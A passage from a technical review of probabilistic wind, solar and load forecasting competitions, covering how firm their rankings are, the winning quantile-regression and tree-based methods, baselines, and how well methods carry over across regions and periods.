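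Browell and colleagues applied the same caution to their combination of the top two teams' forecasts, pointing out that most of its overall lead came from a strong result in Task 2. Over the other five tasks, the combination was on average 0.2 MW worse than Team 20.

### How firm is HEFTCom24's ranking?

The HEFTCom24 paper by Browell and colleagues reports no significance tests between teams. These were the gaps at the top of the forecasting track:

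| Places | Teams | Gap (MWh) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | SVK, UI BUD | 1.00 | 4.3 |
| 2nd and 3rd | UI BUD, Rnt | 1.46 | 5.9 |
| 3rd and 4th | Rnt, GEB | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 4th and 5th | GEB, BridgeForCast | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 5th and 6th | BridgeForCast, LSEG Power Team | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 6th and 7th | LSEG Power Team, sukantabasu | 1.30 | 4.8 |

In Messner and colleagues' weekly trial, the standard deviation of the weekly difference between models was about 5% of the average error. With that much variation, a gap over 13 weeks would need to be about 3% to be twice its standard error. The models in that trial were nearly identical, whereas HEFTCom24's teams used different weather data and methods, so their weekly differences probably varied more and the true threshold is probably higher. On this rough estimate, SVK's lead may well be real but needs a proper test, and the order from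 third to sixth is unsupported.

The ranking was fairly stable. SVK took an early lead and kept it despite a poor spell in early May caused by human error. After the first month, few teams were ever more than two places from their final position. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the leaderboard showed averages since the start, and a team that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. If two teams are equally good and their daily differences are pure chance, the one that leads after 30 days will also lead after 90 days about 70% of the time. It will stay ahead throughout those 60 days about 39% of the time.

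BridgeForCast was the main exception. It was 13th after one month, finished fifth, and had the best score over the last two months. Since it ended 3.16 MWh behind SVK on average, it must have been at least 9.5 MWh behind in the first month. Many teams were still adapting to the cable fault then, so its later results may be a better guide to its method. But nobody chose the last two months as the test period in advance, and with dozens of teams and many possible periods, some team will usually look best over a period that suits it. To show that BridgeForCast had the best method, someone would have to run its final system and SVK's on new data.

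The archived submissions allow a proper test of the published ranking. For each pair of teams, a researcher would remove the days that either one missed, calculate the 90 or so daily differences in loss, and run a Diebold-Mariano test or a block bootstrap on them. The top five teams make ten pairs, so a simple correction for multiple testing lowers the p-value threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.005. All 24 ranked teams make 276 pairs, and about 14 of these would appear significantly different at the 5% level even if every team were equally good.

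Some of the gaps are too small for any practical competition to show whether they are real. If weekly differences varied as much as they did in Messner and colleagues' trial, the 0.7% gap between GEB and BridgeForCast would need about four years of data to reach twice its standard error.

Farrokhabadi and colleagues suggest that organisers could award joint places when scores are statistically indistinguishable. Joint places are hard to assign, however, because a test may find no significant difference between first and second, or between second and third, and still find one between first and third. Organisers can instead resample the days a few thousand times, rank the teams each time, and publish how often each team finished in each place. They can still award prizes by average loss, as announced, and readers can see how much the order depended on the particular days scored.

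## Reproducing the methods that won

The best wind entries since 2014 mostly combined quantile regression with decision trees, and both run on a laptop. The best load entries differed because a month-ahead load forecaster has no useful weather forecast and must describe how much the temperature might vary.

### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression minimises the squared errors, so it predicts an average. Quantile regression instead minimises the pinball loss for one quantile level. A model fitted for the 90% level has about 90% of past outcomes below its predictions. The forecaster fits a separate model for each of the other levels.

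Haben and Giasemidis, who came fourth in the GEFCom2014 load track, used a very simple version. Their model has a linear trend and a few waves that repeat once or twice a year, and it leaves out temperature and the day of the week. They fitted it separately for each hour of the day and each of the 99 quantile levels, which took 2,376 small fits. Rerun over all twelve scored months, the model improved on the benchmark by 48.7% on the competition's weighted measure, compared with 50.8% for the winning team.

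Wind power needs a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, because a straight line can't follow the relationship between wind speed and output. Turbines produce nothing in a light breeze. Output then climbs steeply as the wind strengthens, levels off at full capacity, and drops to zero when turbines shut down in a storm.

### How boosting builds a quantile forecast

A decision tree sorts past hours into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast wind was above 8 metres per second, and predicts one value for each group, called a leaf. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

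Take ten past hours, five with a forecast wind of 6 metres per second and five with 10. Output in the first five was 5, 10, 12, 18 and 30% of capacity, and in the other five 40, 55, 60, 70 and 85%. To build the 80% quantile:

1. Start with one value for all ten hours. Eight of the ten outputs are below 65%, so 65 will do.
2. Mark each hour with the direction in which its forecast should move. Under the pinball loss, hours with output above the forecast get +0.8 and hours below it get −0.2. The size of the miss doesn't matter.
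3. Fit a small tree to these marks. It splits the hours by wind speed, because the marks average −0.2 at 6 metres per second and +0.2 at 10.
4. In each leaf, find the correction that minimises the pinball loss, which is the 80% quantile of the remaining errors. Here the corrections are −41 for the low-wind hours and +12.5 for the high-wind hours.
5. Apply only a fraction of each correction, say a tenth. The forecasts become 60.9 and 66.25.
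6. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

After many rounds, the forecasts approach 24 and 77.5, and in each group four of the five outputs lie below the forecast. The small steps, set by a fraction called the shrinkage or learning rate, matter when there are dozens of inputs because they stop any one tree from fitting noise that later trees can't undo.

Browell and colleagues, who entered EEM20 as Team 12, used 1,000 trees for each model, with at least 30 hours in each leaf. They tuned only shrinkage and tree depth, separately for each region. Trees struggle with extreme quantiles because a leaf with only 30 hours has about three below its 10% quantile and none below its 1% quantile.

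### Inputs from the wind forecast

As on the two evenings at Hornsea 1, the same forecast for one hour can deserve a narrow range in settled weather and a wide one when a front is due. A model that receives only the target hour's wind speed can't tell these cases apart, so forecasters give it the neighbouring hours too. The usual inputs are:

| Input | How to make it | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
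| Wind speed over the area | Average, highest and lowest speed across the grid points | Differences within a region |
| Lags and leads | Forecast speed one and two hours before and after the target hour | Fronts that come early or late |
| Rolling mean | Average speed from two hours before to two hours after | Doubtful timing |
| Direction | Sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359° and 1° are close together | Turbines that shelter each other; hills |
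| Estimated power | Hub-height wind speed put through a typical turbine's power curve and multiplied by capacity | The steep part of the curve |
| Temperature | Forecast value, plus the average and minimum over the past 24 hours | Ice on the blades |

Team 12 used nearly all of these and also gave the trees the median forecasts for neighbouring regions. But the trees were less accurate with both the ensemble's individual wind forecasts and their average than with the average alone. Removing the least useful inputs at the end improved the forecasts in three of the four regions.

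GEB, which placed fourth in HEFTCom24, used far fewer inputs. Pu and colleagues describe how the team reduced the grid points around Hornsea 1, 36 from the German weather forecast and 9 from the American one, to the average, highest and lowest wind speed at 100 metres. The team used these three values at the target time, an earlier time and a later time, which gave nine inputs for each weather source. They used an automatic ranking to find candidate inputs, then chose among them by testing on held-out data. The final inputs did not include wind direction.

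### The winning wind entries of 2014 and 2020

Landry and colleagues won the GEFCom2014 wind track by fitting a separate boosted model for each farm and quantile. With ten farms and 99 quantiles, each task required 990 models, which the team could automate because they all followed the same procedure. They smoothed the main wind input to allow for errors in the forecast. A second layer of models then added information about correlated farms. Entrants had no map, so only the other farms' data could show them the weather at more than one point.

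Nagy, Barta and colleagues (2016) took second place in *GEFCom2014* with a quantile regression forest combined with a stack of other trees. A random forest grows several hundred trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, instead of having each tree correct the last. To forecast a new hour, a quantile regression forest collects the past outcomes in the leaves that the hour falls into and takes the quantiles from them. Because all the quantiles come from one set of outcomes, they can't cross. Nagy and colleagues still had to repair crossings after mixing the forest with the second model, and they did so with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order.

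A quantile regression forest also won EEM20. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Wind Power Generation for the EEM20 Competition*, by Bellinguer, Mahler and colleagues, describes Team 20's entry. The team first searched the weather maps for similar past weather patterns and calculated variables related to wind power. They then clustered the wind farms with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and trained the forest on the resulting small set of inputs.

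This preparation kept information that the runners-up had discarded. Team 12 averaged the weather over the wind farms in each region, and said the first thing they would improve was the missing spatial detail. Bellinguer and colleagues give their lead as 6.7% over second place and 14.7% over third, relative to their own loss. Measured the usual way, as reductions in the other teams' losses, these leads are 6.3% and 12.8%.

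Team 12's strength was in combining two models. One was a set of boosted trees and the other a set of generalised additive models. An additive model predicts the outcome as a sum of smooth curves, one for each input, and the fitting procedure penalises curves that wiggle more than the data justify. The trees were better near the middle of the distribution and the additive models better towards the tails, so the team gave each quantile level α its own weight:

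combined quantile = w(α) × trees + (1 − w(α)) × additive model

Suppose the trees put the 10% quantile at 130 MW and the additive model puts it at 100 MW. With a weight of 0.4 on the trees, the combined quantile is 112 MW. At the median, where the trees are more reliable, the weight might be 0.7. The team tried a grid of weights for each region and kept those with the lowest pinball loss on held-out data. The combination beat both models in all four regions.

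### SVK's stacked models and the extra weather forecast

The competition paper by Browell and colleagues sets out the method behind SVK's winning loss of 22.18 MWh:

1. For each of three weather sources, train one boosted-tree model for wind and one for solar. The inputs are the forecasts at every grid point, their earlier values, their changes over time, and the calendar. SVK used the open-source library CatBoost, which can fit all nine quantiles in one model.
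2. Cap the wind quantiles at the capacity available that day.
3. For each quantile level, fit a linear quantile regression whose inputs are all 27 first-stage predictions (nine quantiles from each of three sources). Do this separately for wind and solar.
4. Add the wind and solar quantiles level by level, with a small adjustment for the correlation between them.

Stacking trains a second model on the outputs of the first ones. The second model learns how much to rely on each weather source, and it can use one source's median to correct another's 10% quantile. SVK tuned the number of trees and left every other setting at its default. If one source's files were missing, the team filled the gap with predictions from the other sources, which was useful because technical problems delayed the weather data during the competition.

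The third source was the Norwegian ensemble, whose 8% gain could alone account for SVK's lead over UI BUD. The team's own account, *The HEFTCom2024 winning model* (Olauson, Viotti and Huss, 2026), also credits the separate wind and solar models, the handling of the cable fault and never missing a submission.

In *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of extra weather sources on nine Belgian offshore farms. They trained on 2021 to 2023 and tested on 2024, using weather from a single point for the whole offshore zone. A model that used five weather forecasts had a mean absolute error 17% lower than the average for models using one, and 23% lower than the worst of them. A forecaster who already has the best of the five would gain less, and one with a full weather grid may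 also have less to gain from another source.

Part of the gain from combining forecasts comes from their errors partly cancelling. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size with a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of their average is about 5% smaller. A second forecast with nearly the same errors adds almost nothing, however accurate it is.

The spread of an ensemble from a single weather model did not help Team 12. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* describes a method for forecasting 6 to 162 hours ahead that accounts for uncertainty in both the weather and the conversion to power. The method improved short-term forecasts when the weather was especially uncertain. A model based on a single weather forecast may therefore do well on average but give poor ranges on the days that worry an operator most.

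Adding wind and solar quantiles level by level, as SVK did in its last step, treats the two as always being high or low together, relative to their forecasts. If the 80% interval is 400 MW wide for wind and 300 MW for solar, the interval for the total is then 700 MW wide, whereas it would be 500 MW if the two were independent and normally distributed. GEB therefore predicted 101 quantile levels for each and calculated the distribution of the total from them. SVK's adjustment brought only a very small benefit, probably because either wind or solar accounts for most of the uncertainty in many hours.

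Forecasting wind and solar separately seems to matter more. Three-quarters of the teams did so, including nine of the top ten. Teams that forecast the total directly found it harder to adapt to the cable fault, because they had no separate wind forecast to cap.

### Third place without trees

Team Rnt came third in HEFTCom24 without using tree-based models. It had its own AI weather models, neural networks that learn to predict the weather from past data instead of solving physical equations. Their inputs included weather station measurements, radar and satellite images, and the starting conditions from conventional weather models.

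Rnt trained neural networks to predict wind and solar power from a weather network's embeddings, rather than simply feeding the predicted wind speed into a power model. Embeddings are the long lists of numbers that a network uses internally to represent the state of the weather. They can hold information that a standard forecast file leaves out, such as how sharp a front is.

The result shows that trees aren't necessary for a top-three place, but we can't separate the effect of the neural networks from that of the weather data, because Rnt had observations and a weather model that no other team had. A fair test would give boosted trees the same embeddings, or give Rnt's networks the standard weather files.

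### How temperature scenarios turn one forecast into a range

Forecasters in the load competitions usually produced a range of forecasts by running a single-value regression with many possible temperatures. In the Vanilla benchmark of Ziel and Liu, for example, the regression lets the effect of temperature differ by month and hour. They fitted it to the latest 24 months of data, then ran it with the temperatures of 2001 to 2010.

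For the small utility whose load at 6 pm on a January weekday is 170 MW at 0°C and rises by 4 MW for each degree of cold, invented temperatures for ten past years might give:

| Past year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | −14 | −9 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Load (MW) | 226 | 206 | 194 | 186 | 178 | 170 | 166 | 158 | 150 | 138 |

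The median is 174 MW, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. Every quantile above 90% is 226 MW, because only one year was that cold.

These ten loads leave out the regression's own error and rely on only a few past years of temperatures. Dordonnat, Pichavant and Pierrot (2016), who came second in the load track, addressed both problems in *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*. They simulated new temperature series with a statistical model and drew at random from the load model's past errors to build the distribution.

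In the January example, the temperatures alone give a standard deviation of about 25 MW, and adding errors of 5 MW raises it by only 2%. On a mild evening, when few people heat or cool their homes, all ten years would give nearly the same load, so most of the uncertainty would come from the past errors.

Getting the size of those errors wrong can be as bad as leaving them out. Ziel and Liu's lasso method included random errors but assumed they were the same size all year, although load is usually less variable at night and in mild seasons. It beat the Vanilla scenarios in every month of 2011 except September, October and November. In October its loss was 5.20, against 3.53 for the Vanilla scenarios, probably because its ranges were too wide.

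Vanilla's average loss was 3% higher when Ziel and Liu fitted it to five years of training data instead of two. Liu had used five years for most of the competition tasks, and the difference became clear only afterwards.

### Other load entries

Researchers at the French electricity company EDF took first and second place in the GEFCom2014 load track, according to the list by Hong (2015), in *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014*. The winners, Tololo, also won the price track. Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, explain their method, which they call quantGAM:

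1. Fit an additive model to predict the average load.
2. Fit a second additive model to the squared errors of the first. This predicts how variable the load will be.
3. For each quantile level, fit a linear quantile regression with the predicted average and variability as its inputs.

The additive models fit the curved relationship between temperature and load, which leaves the quantile regressions with only two inputs and keeps them stable even at the 1% and 99% levels. The team fed a temperature model into the load model for forecasts from two days to a month ahead, and used a different pair of models for the first two days.

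Tololo also used expert aggregation. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, a 2023 paper on local loads, defines this as a weighted sum of several models' predictions, with weights that change over time. In the most common version, a model's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total past loss), where η sets how quickly the weights change. With η at 0.1 and total losses of 100, 102 and 110, three models get weights of 46%, 37% and 17%. Tololo used aggregation mainly for prices, so it does not explain their win in the load track.

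Haben and Giasemidis based their entry on kernel density estimation. To forecast 6 pm on a Tuesday, this method places a small bell curve on the load of each past Tuesday at 6 pm and adds the curves into a distribution. Tuesdays from the same time of year get more weight. A more elaborate version also gave weight to similar hours of the week, and another version gave weight to hours with similar temperatures.

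They later mixed these methods with their simple quantile regression. They used the temperature method for the first day of each month and a weighted average of the other two for the rest, with different weights for each part of the month. This hybrid was their best method for September to November 2011, with an average loss of 5.36 against 5.41 for the next best. In December its loss was 9.55, compared with 7.84 for their oldest and simplest density method. Over all four months, the temperature method alone did better than the hybrid.

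Ziel and Liu used the lasso, starting with far more variables than a forecaster would choose by hand, including the load in each of the previous 1,200 hours. The lasso minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which reduces most of them to zero. Ziel and Liu then simulated 10,000 possible futures for temperature and load together and calculated the quantiles from these simulations.

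The leading GEFCom2017 entries varied just as much. Ziel used quantile regression, and Dolinský's team used a regression with shifted past temperatures. Pu and colleagues count Roach's entry among the successful boosted-tree methods. Smyl and Hua came third in the qualifying match with boosted trees, quantile regression forests and neural networks, as they describe in *Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting* (2019). They took an unweighted average of the models' quantiles at each level.

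### What the results support

| Competition | Place | Entry | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 wind | 1 | Landry and colleagues | Boosted trees |
| GEFCom2014 wind | 2 | Nagy and colleagues | Forests and boosted trees |
| EEM20 | 1 | Bellinguer and colleagues | Quantile regression forest |
| EEM20 | 2 | Team 12 | Boosted trees and additive models |
| EEM20 | 3 | Basu and colleagues | Neural network |
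| HEFTCom24 | 1 | SVK | Stacked boosted trees |
| HEFTCom24 | 3 | Rnt | Neural networks on AI weather models |
| GEFCom2014 load | 1 | Gaillard and colleagues | Additive models and quantile regression |
| GEFCom2014 load | 2 | Dordonnat and colleagues | Regression with simulated temperatures |
| GEFCom2014 load | 3 | Xie | Linear regression with temperature scenarios |
| GEFCom2014 load | 4 | Haben and Giasemidis | Kernel density and quantile regression |
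| GEFCom2017 load | 3 | Smyl and Hua | Average of trees and neural networks |

Trees are common among the wind winners and rare among the load winners of 2014. This is weak evidence that trees are better for wind, because most wind entrants use them. If 80% of teams use trees and the choice makes no difference, one of those teams will win about 80% of the time.

Most teams in HEFTCom24 used most or all of the same methods: boosted trees, combining several models, selecting inputs and tuning settings. Yet the tenth-best entry's loss was 25% higher than SVK's, and some teams did far worse. Browell and colleagues attribute the differences to implementation. The top teams chose inputs by testing them on held-out data or by measuring how much the model relied on them, while lower-ranked teams tended to choose by exploring the data.

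Comparisons made by one team on the same inputs are more informative than the rankings, and they don't favour one class of model either. Team 12's trees were better at some quantiles and its additive models at others. Tololo also tried random forests and boosted trees, but *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014* (Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec, 2016) describes only the methods that had worked best. The available inputs can also determine which class of model works best. Browell and Gilbert had no weather forecasts in EEM 2017 and won with autoregressive models, which predict output from its recent values.

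The evidence for combining models is stronger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*, built 13 models from neural networks, random forests and boosted trees and tested them on New England loads and Irish household meters. They combined the forecasts using positive weights that added up to one, estimated separately for each quantile. The combination's pinball loss was on average 4.39% lower than the best single model's. They fitted the models on one stretch of data, tuned them on a second, estimated the weights on a third and tested on a fourth. Without the third stretch, the weights would favour whichever model had fitted its training data too closely.

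Combining forecasts can go wrong when there is too little data to estimate the weights. Haben and Giasemidis estimated the weights for their hybrid from as few as six earlier months. With the final weights applied to the whole year, the hybrid would have scored 51.4% and beaten the winner, but most of those months had been used to set the weights. Smyl and Hua's plain average is safer when data is this limited.

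The evidence also supports careful validation. Haben and Giasemidis once tuned a method on the same month of the previous year because this had worked better for the month before. It did badly in the next task and they abandoned it. One month is too little evidence for such a choice. Validation should also leave the same gap between the last data and the forecast as the real task does. Team 12 divided every month among three groups for testing, which balanced the seasons well but let their models learn from months after the ones being tested. This is acceptable for choosing the depth of a tree, but it gives a poor estimate of the score in a growing region.

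### The baseline a new method should beat

A new day-ahead wind method should beat a well-made set of boosted trees:

1. Express output as a share of the capacity available at the time.
2. Make the inputs in the table above from every weather source in the dataset.
3. Train boosted trees on the pinball loss, one set for each source. Choose the number of trees on later months than those used for training.
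4. Combine the sources with a linear quantile regression fitted to further held-out months, or average them if there is little data.
5. Sort the quantiles and cap them between zero and the available capacity.

GEB's version took under 30 seconds to train each quantile, so even its 202 first-stage wind models needed less than two hours.

Bruninx and colleagues then added conformal calibration. They set aside a year of data and measured how far each outcome fell outside the predicted interval, counting outcomes inside it as negative distances. For an 80% interval, both ends move outwards by the 80% quantile of these distances, for example 2% of capacity. The resulting interval contains the stated share of outcomes as long as future data resemble the year set aside, which they won't after an export cable breaks or many new turbines are added.

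On the Belgian farms, these calibrated trees had an average CRPS of 5.7% of capacity. Two methods that predicted bell curves did worse, with a Gaussian process at 6.3% and boosted trees at 6.0%. Bell curves fit wind power badly when output is near zero. At wind speeds too low for the turbines to start, the bell-curve trees had a CRPS of 1.4%, against 0.7% for the calibrated trees.

The best method was Treeffuser, which uses boosted trees in a diffusion model. It learns to turn random noise into plausible outputs, and the forecaster computes quantiles from 50 of these samples. It scored 5.6%, about 2% better than the calibrated trees, and took about 0.3 seconds to forecast each hour. Untuned, it clearly overfitted, scoring 1.8% on its training data and 6.0% on the test year. The printed formula for the CRPS lacks the factor of two, but the reported scores are about 70% of the mean absolute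 error, so they look like the full CRPS.

The minimum baseline for month-ahead load is the Vanilla regression with ten years of temperatures, fitted to the latest two years, which has a loss of 8.05 on GEFCom2014-L. A method presented as among the best should also beat the lasso's 7.44 and Tololo's 7.51 on the same twelve months. It is also worth averaging the Vanilla scenarios with Haben and Giasemidis's quantile regression. Both models take minutes to fit, and their errors differ because the Vanilla scenarios depend entirely on temperature, which the quantile regression ignores.

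## Testing a method on other regions and later periods

A method that beats the Vanilla regression and the lasso on GEFCom2014-L has done so for one American utility in 2011. Anyone who wants to use it on a Danish wind farm, or next winter, has to assume that the result carries over. That can mean three things:

- The recipe carries over: someone follows the same steps with data from the new place, refits everything, and gets a good forecast.
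- The fitted model carries over: it works in the new place or the later year as it stands.
- The ranking carries over: if boosted trees beat a neural network in Sweden, they also beat it in Texas.

The competitions mostly tested whether a method works when it is refitted to data from each place or period. EEM20's teams applied their methods to four regions, and GEFCom2014's wind entrants applied theirs to ten farms, but they had past output from every place and could refit after each task. None of the four probabilistic competitions asked for a forecast of a place without past output. HEFTCom24 came closest to testing whether an already fitted model works under new conditions, because a cable fault and new solar panels changed the portfolio just before scoring began. No competition tested whether a ranking of methods holds in other regions or periods, since different teams entered each one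 with different tools.

Browell and Gilbert won EEM 2017 and were on the team that came second in EEM20, and Ziel finished near the top of GEFCom2014-E, GEFCom2017 and the post-COVID load competition. All three used different methods each time. This suggests that a forecaster's skill carries over to new competitions better than any one method does, but the evidence is weak because nobody has counted the teams that did well once and badly the next time.

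### Four Swedish regions

EEM20's regions differ in climate and terrain as well as size. Turbines in the northern regions, SE1 and SE2, face colder weather and sometimes ice on the blades. Arends, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasting combining deep learning architectures*, give the average terrain height as 476 metres in SE2 and 73 metres in SE4. Their team, DeepWinds, was a second team from Delft and trained the same neural network separately for each region.

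The best settings differed between regions. One of these was the batch size, the number of training examples the network processes before each adjustment of its weights. These are the losses for two otherwise identical versions:

| | SE1 | SE2 | SE3 | SE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss with batches of 64 (MW) | 34.6 | 139.6 | 92.2 | 60.5 |
| Pinball loss with batches of 32 (MW) | 32.2 | 148.3 | 106.0 | 58.2 |

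A team that tuned on SE1 alone would have chosen a batch size of 32 and done 15% worse in SE3 than with 64. But choosing the better batch size for each region lowers the average error over all four by only about 1%, compared with using 64 everywhere. A setting that does reasonably well in every region may therefore be safer for a new region than one that is best in a single region.

After the competition, the team found that the better batch size also depended on the season. Batches of 32 did better in winter in SE1 and SE4, and in summer in SE2 and SE3. Choosing the settings by region and season cut the team's final score from 80.38 MW in the competition to 57.55 MW, still behind the third team's 51.52 MW. There is no obvious physical reason why a batch size should suit winter in one region and summer in another, so part of the pattern may be chance. The team also chose the settings behind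 the 57.55 MW score after it knew the outcomes.

Team 12's results are better evidence that a method can carry over. The combination by Browell and colleagues, tuned separately for each region, beat both of its parts in all six tasks and all four regions. These results come from held-out parts of the training data. Because neighbouring regions share much of their weather, the comparisons amount to fewer than 24 separate tests.

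EEM20's data also allow a stricter test. A researcher could fit a model to three regions, with output as a share of capacity, and forecast the fourth without using any of that region's output data. SE4 would be a hard case, because the relationship between 10-metre wind and power that a model learns from northern hills and forests may not hold on a low southern coast.

### Wind farms on land and at sea

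*Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* is a much broader test, covering 73 British wind farms, 34 on land and 39 at sea, with 2021, 2022 and 2023 as separate test years. One of its reference methods uses boosted trees and builds on the top two GEFCom2014 wind entries. The study refits this method for each farm, using 513 tree models per farm and a single detailed weather forecast as input.

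A rival method converts each of 50 ensemble weather forecasts into power and then corrects the spread of the results. The tree-based method was better for the first few days, but the ensemble method overtook it at about four days ahead on land and three days ahead at sea. At some offshore farms, the ensemble method was better even a few hours ahead.

To explain the change, the study measures the uncertainty from the weather forecast and from its conversion to power in the same units. For the weather, it converts every ensemble member to power and takes the interquartile range of the results. For the conversion, it takes the average interquartile range of the power distribution that the model predicts for a given weather forecast. Up to about 48 hours ahead, the conversion is usually the larger source of uncertainty. The weather typically becomes the larger source two to three days ahead,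 and sooner at sea than on land, probably because the flat, uniform sea surface makes the conversion more predictable.

For most farms, the British results support Team 12's finding that an ensemble's spread adds little to day-ahead forecasts, but they show that this does not extend to forecasts made three days ahead.

Other rankings also changed with the site. EMOS, a standard correction for ensemble forecasts, adjusts their centre and spread to match past outcomes. Up to three days ahead, it improved forecasts for offshore farms but made those for onshore farms slightly worse. Beyond three days, it improved onshore forecasts and made little difference offshore. Testing only on offshore farms would have led to the wrong conclusion about onshore farms, and vice versa.

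The weather data can also affect how methods rank. The study's own method, which uses the ensemble, did worse than the tree recipe up to a day ahead when the trees had hourly winds at 10 and 100 metres. When the trees had only 10-metre winds every six hours, like the ensemble, the two methods performed about equally on the first day. A ranking from GEFCom2014, which has winds at both heights, may therefore not hold on EEM20, which has only 10-metre winds.

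The study tests whether a method transfers across differences in weather and terrain, but not in how farms are run, because it allows for reduced capacity and leaves out deliberate cutbacks. Some of the 73 farms are units of a larger site, such as unit 4 of London Array, so the study covers fewer than 73 independent places.

### When the wind farm itself changes

Forecasts for a later period can fail even if weather patterns stay the same, because the capacity figures may be wrong. In SE1, where capacity was growing fast, Team 12 compared the listed capacity with the highest recorded output and lowered the capacity figures by hand. The corrections averaged 5% and reduced the pinball loss by 10%.

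The gain is twice the correction because a small error in capacity can be large relative to the typical forecast error. Suppose the register lists 1,000 MW but only 950 MW is running, and the forecast is for output at 60% of capacity. The forecast is then centred on 600 MW instead of 570 MW, a bias of 30 MW. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 60 MW, this bias raises the expected CRPS of a bell-curve forecast by about 12%. Half that bias would raise it by only about 3%, because the increase is roughly proportional to the square of the bias. Large errors during a few months of rapid building therefore raise the year's CRPS more than a small error all year with the same average size.

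The highest recorded output is an imperfect guide to capacity because the wind is rarely strong everywhere in a region at once. DeepWinds capped its forecasts at between 65% and 88% of installed capacity, based on past data. To detect a register that overstates capacity, a forecaster should compare the highest output, as a percentage of registered capacity, with its usual value for the region, using only the output data available at the time. Team 12 could update its figures only every two months, when the organisers released data, whereas a company can check them daily.

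The proportions were the same for HEFTCom24's solar panels as for SE1. Capacity had grown by 5%, and GEB's correction cut the loss by 10%. When Pu and colleagues fitted the correction only once, to the first days of the competition, the loss fell from 15.25 to 14.06 MWh. Refitting it every day lowered the loss to 13.71 MWh, so about three-quarters of the gain came from a single adjustment. The team didn't use this kind of correction for wind, because changes there are less regular and a flexible curve fitted to a few weeks of data could fit noise.

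#### The cable fault

Forecasts need different corrections for new turbines and for a cable fault. New turbines raise a region's output by the same percentage in light and strong wind, so the forecaster should scale the forecast up by that percentage. If a fault leaves a cable able to carry only 800 of a farm's 1,200 MW, the forecaster should cap the forecast at 800 MW. In a moderate wind that would normally give 500 MW, the farm still produces 500 MW, but multiplying the forecast by two-thirds would give 333 MW. If the fault instead disconnects a third of the turbines, multiplying by two-thirds is correct.

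According to Browell and colleagues, the HEFTCom24 teams tried both approaches with Hornsea 1, and some retrained their models on past output capped at the new limit. GEB capped its wind forecasts slightly below the reported limit because the farm's highest output usually stayed under that limit. The team set the cap between 90% and 100% of the reported capacity, with higher caps for the upper quantiles than for the lower ones so that the quantiles couldn't cross. It adjusted these percentages as new output data arrived.

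The benchmark did not account for the fault, so its poor score is weak evidence about its statistical method. A researcher who reruns old methods on this period should give all of them the same capacity notices. Otherwise, differences in their scores will mostly reflect which methods used the notices.

#### Negative prices

No team reported accounting for negative prices. After the shutdown on 23 March, similar events occurred on 6, 7 and 13 April. The 37 affected hours were less than 2% of the scored period, but an unexpected shutdown produces large forecast losses. If a team's forecasts for the wind farm were around 400 MWh in each of the 14 half-hours on 23 March, the shutdown added about 200 MWh of pinball loss in each one. That raises the team's average for the whole competition by about 0.6 MWh, more than the gap between third and fourth place. The shutdown affected the ranking less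 than this suggests, because every team missed it.

Predicting such a shutdown requires a price forecast. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that prices will stop the farm should set the 10% quantile to zero, however strong the wind. Most methods can't do this because they use only weather data. Negative prices may become more or less common as a country builds more wind and solar power, so the share of affected hours in 2024 is a poor guide to later years.

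### How much history to use

After an abrupt change, recent data can be more useful than a sophisticated model of the old pattern. In the post-COVID load competition, the benchmark used only data from about the past week, yet one of the organisers' tests couldn't distinguish the teams in sixth to tenth place from it. This evidence comes from one city over 30 days.

Older data can also hurt in ordinary times. When Ziel and Liu fitted the Vanilla regression to five years of GEFCom2014-L's load data instead of two, it did worse in nine of the twelve months:

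| | April | May | June | July | October | Average of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5.05 | 7.37 | 6.75 | 9.60 | 3.53 | 8.05 |
| Five years | 5.67 | 7.98 | 6.48 | 9.08 | 4.53 | 8.32 |

April, May and October account for more than two-thirds of the difference. In mild months temperature hardly affects load, so the range of scenarios is narrow and an outdated level of demand does more harm to the forecast. In June and July, when air conditioning matters, five years of data did better, perhaps because they contain more hot days from which to learn how load responds to heat. A paired test on the twelve monthly differences gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the finding is suggestive. The comparison also covers only two lengths of data, and another length, such as three years, could be best.

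The two-year window applies only to the load model. It would be too short for the temperature scenarios, because two Januaries give very little information about how cold the next one could be. A forecaster should choose the length of history for each separately.

A method's best settings can also change over time. Ziel and Liu chose how many earlier hours of temperature to include in the Recency regression by testing on the year before each forecast. For GEFCom2014-E, the best number was nine hours for 2010, zero for 2011, eight for 2012, and 13 for both 2013 and 2014. Recency still beat Vanilla in all five years, so the procedure for choosing the number kept working even as the best number changed.

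### The same methods on several datasets

Few studies run identical methods on more than one competition's data. Ziel and Liu did so for two load datasets:

| Method | GEFCom2014-L, 12 months | GEFCom2014-E, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 7.44 | 54.69 |
| Recency regression | 7.95 | 62.07 |
| Vanilla regression | 8.05 | 64.78 |
| Lasso's improvement over Vanilla | 7.6% | 15.6% |

The methods rank in the same order on both tasks, although one requires forecasts a month ahead and the other a year ahead. This is some of the best evidence from the competitions that a ranking can carry over from one task to another. There are exceptions, since Vanilla and Recency both beat the lasso in three autumn months of 2011, and Recency beat it in 2013.

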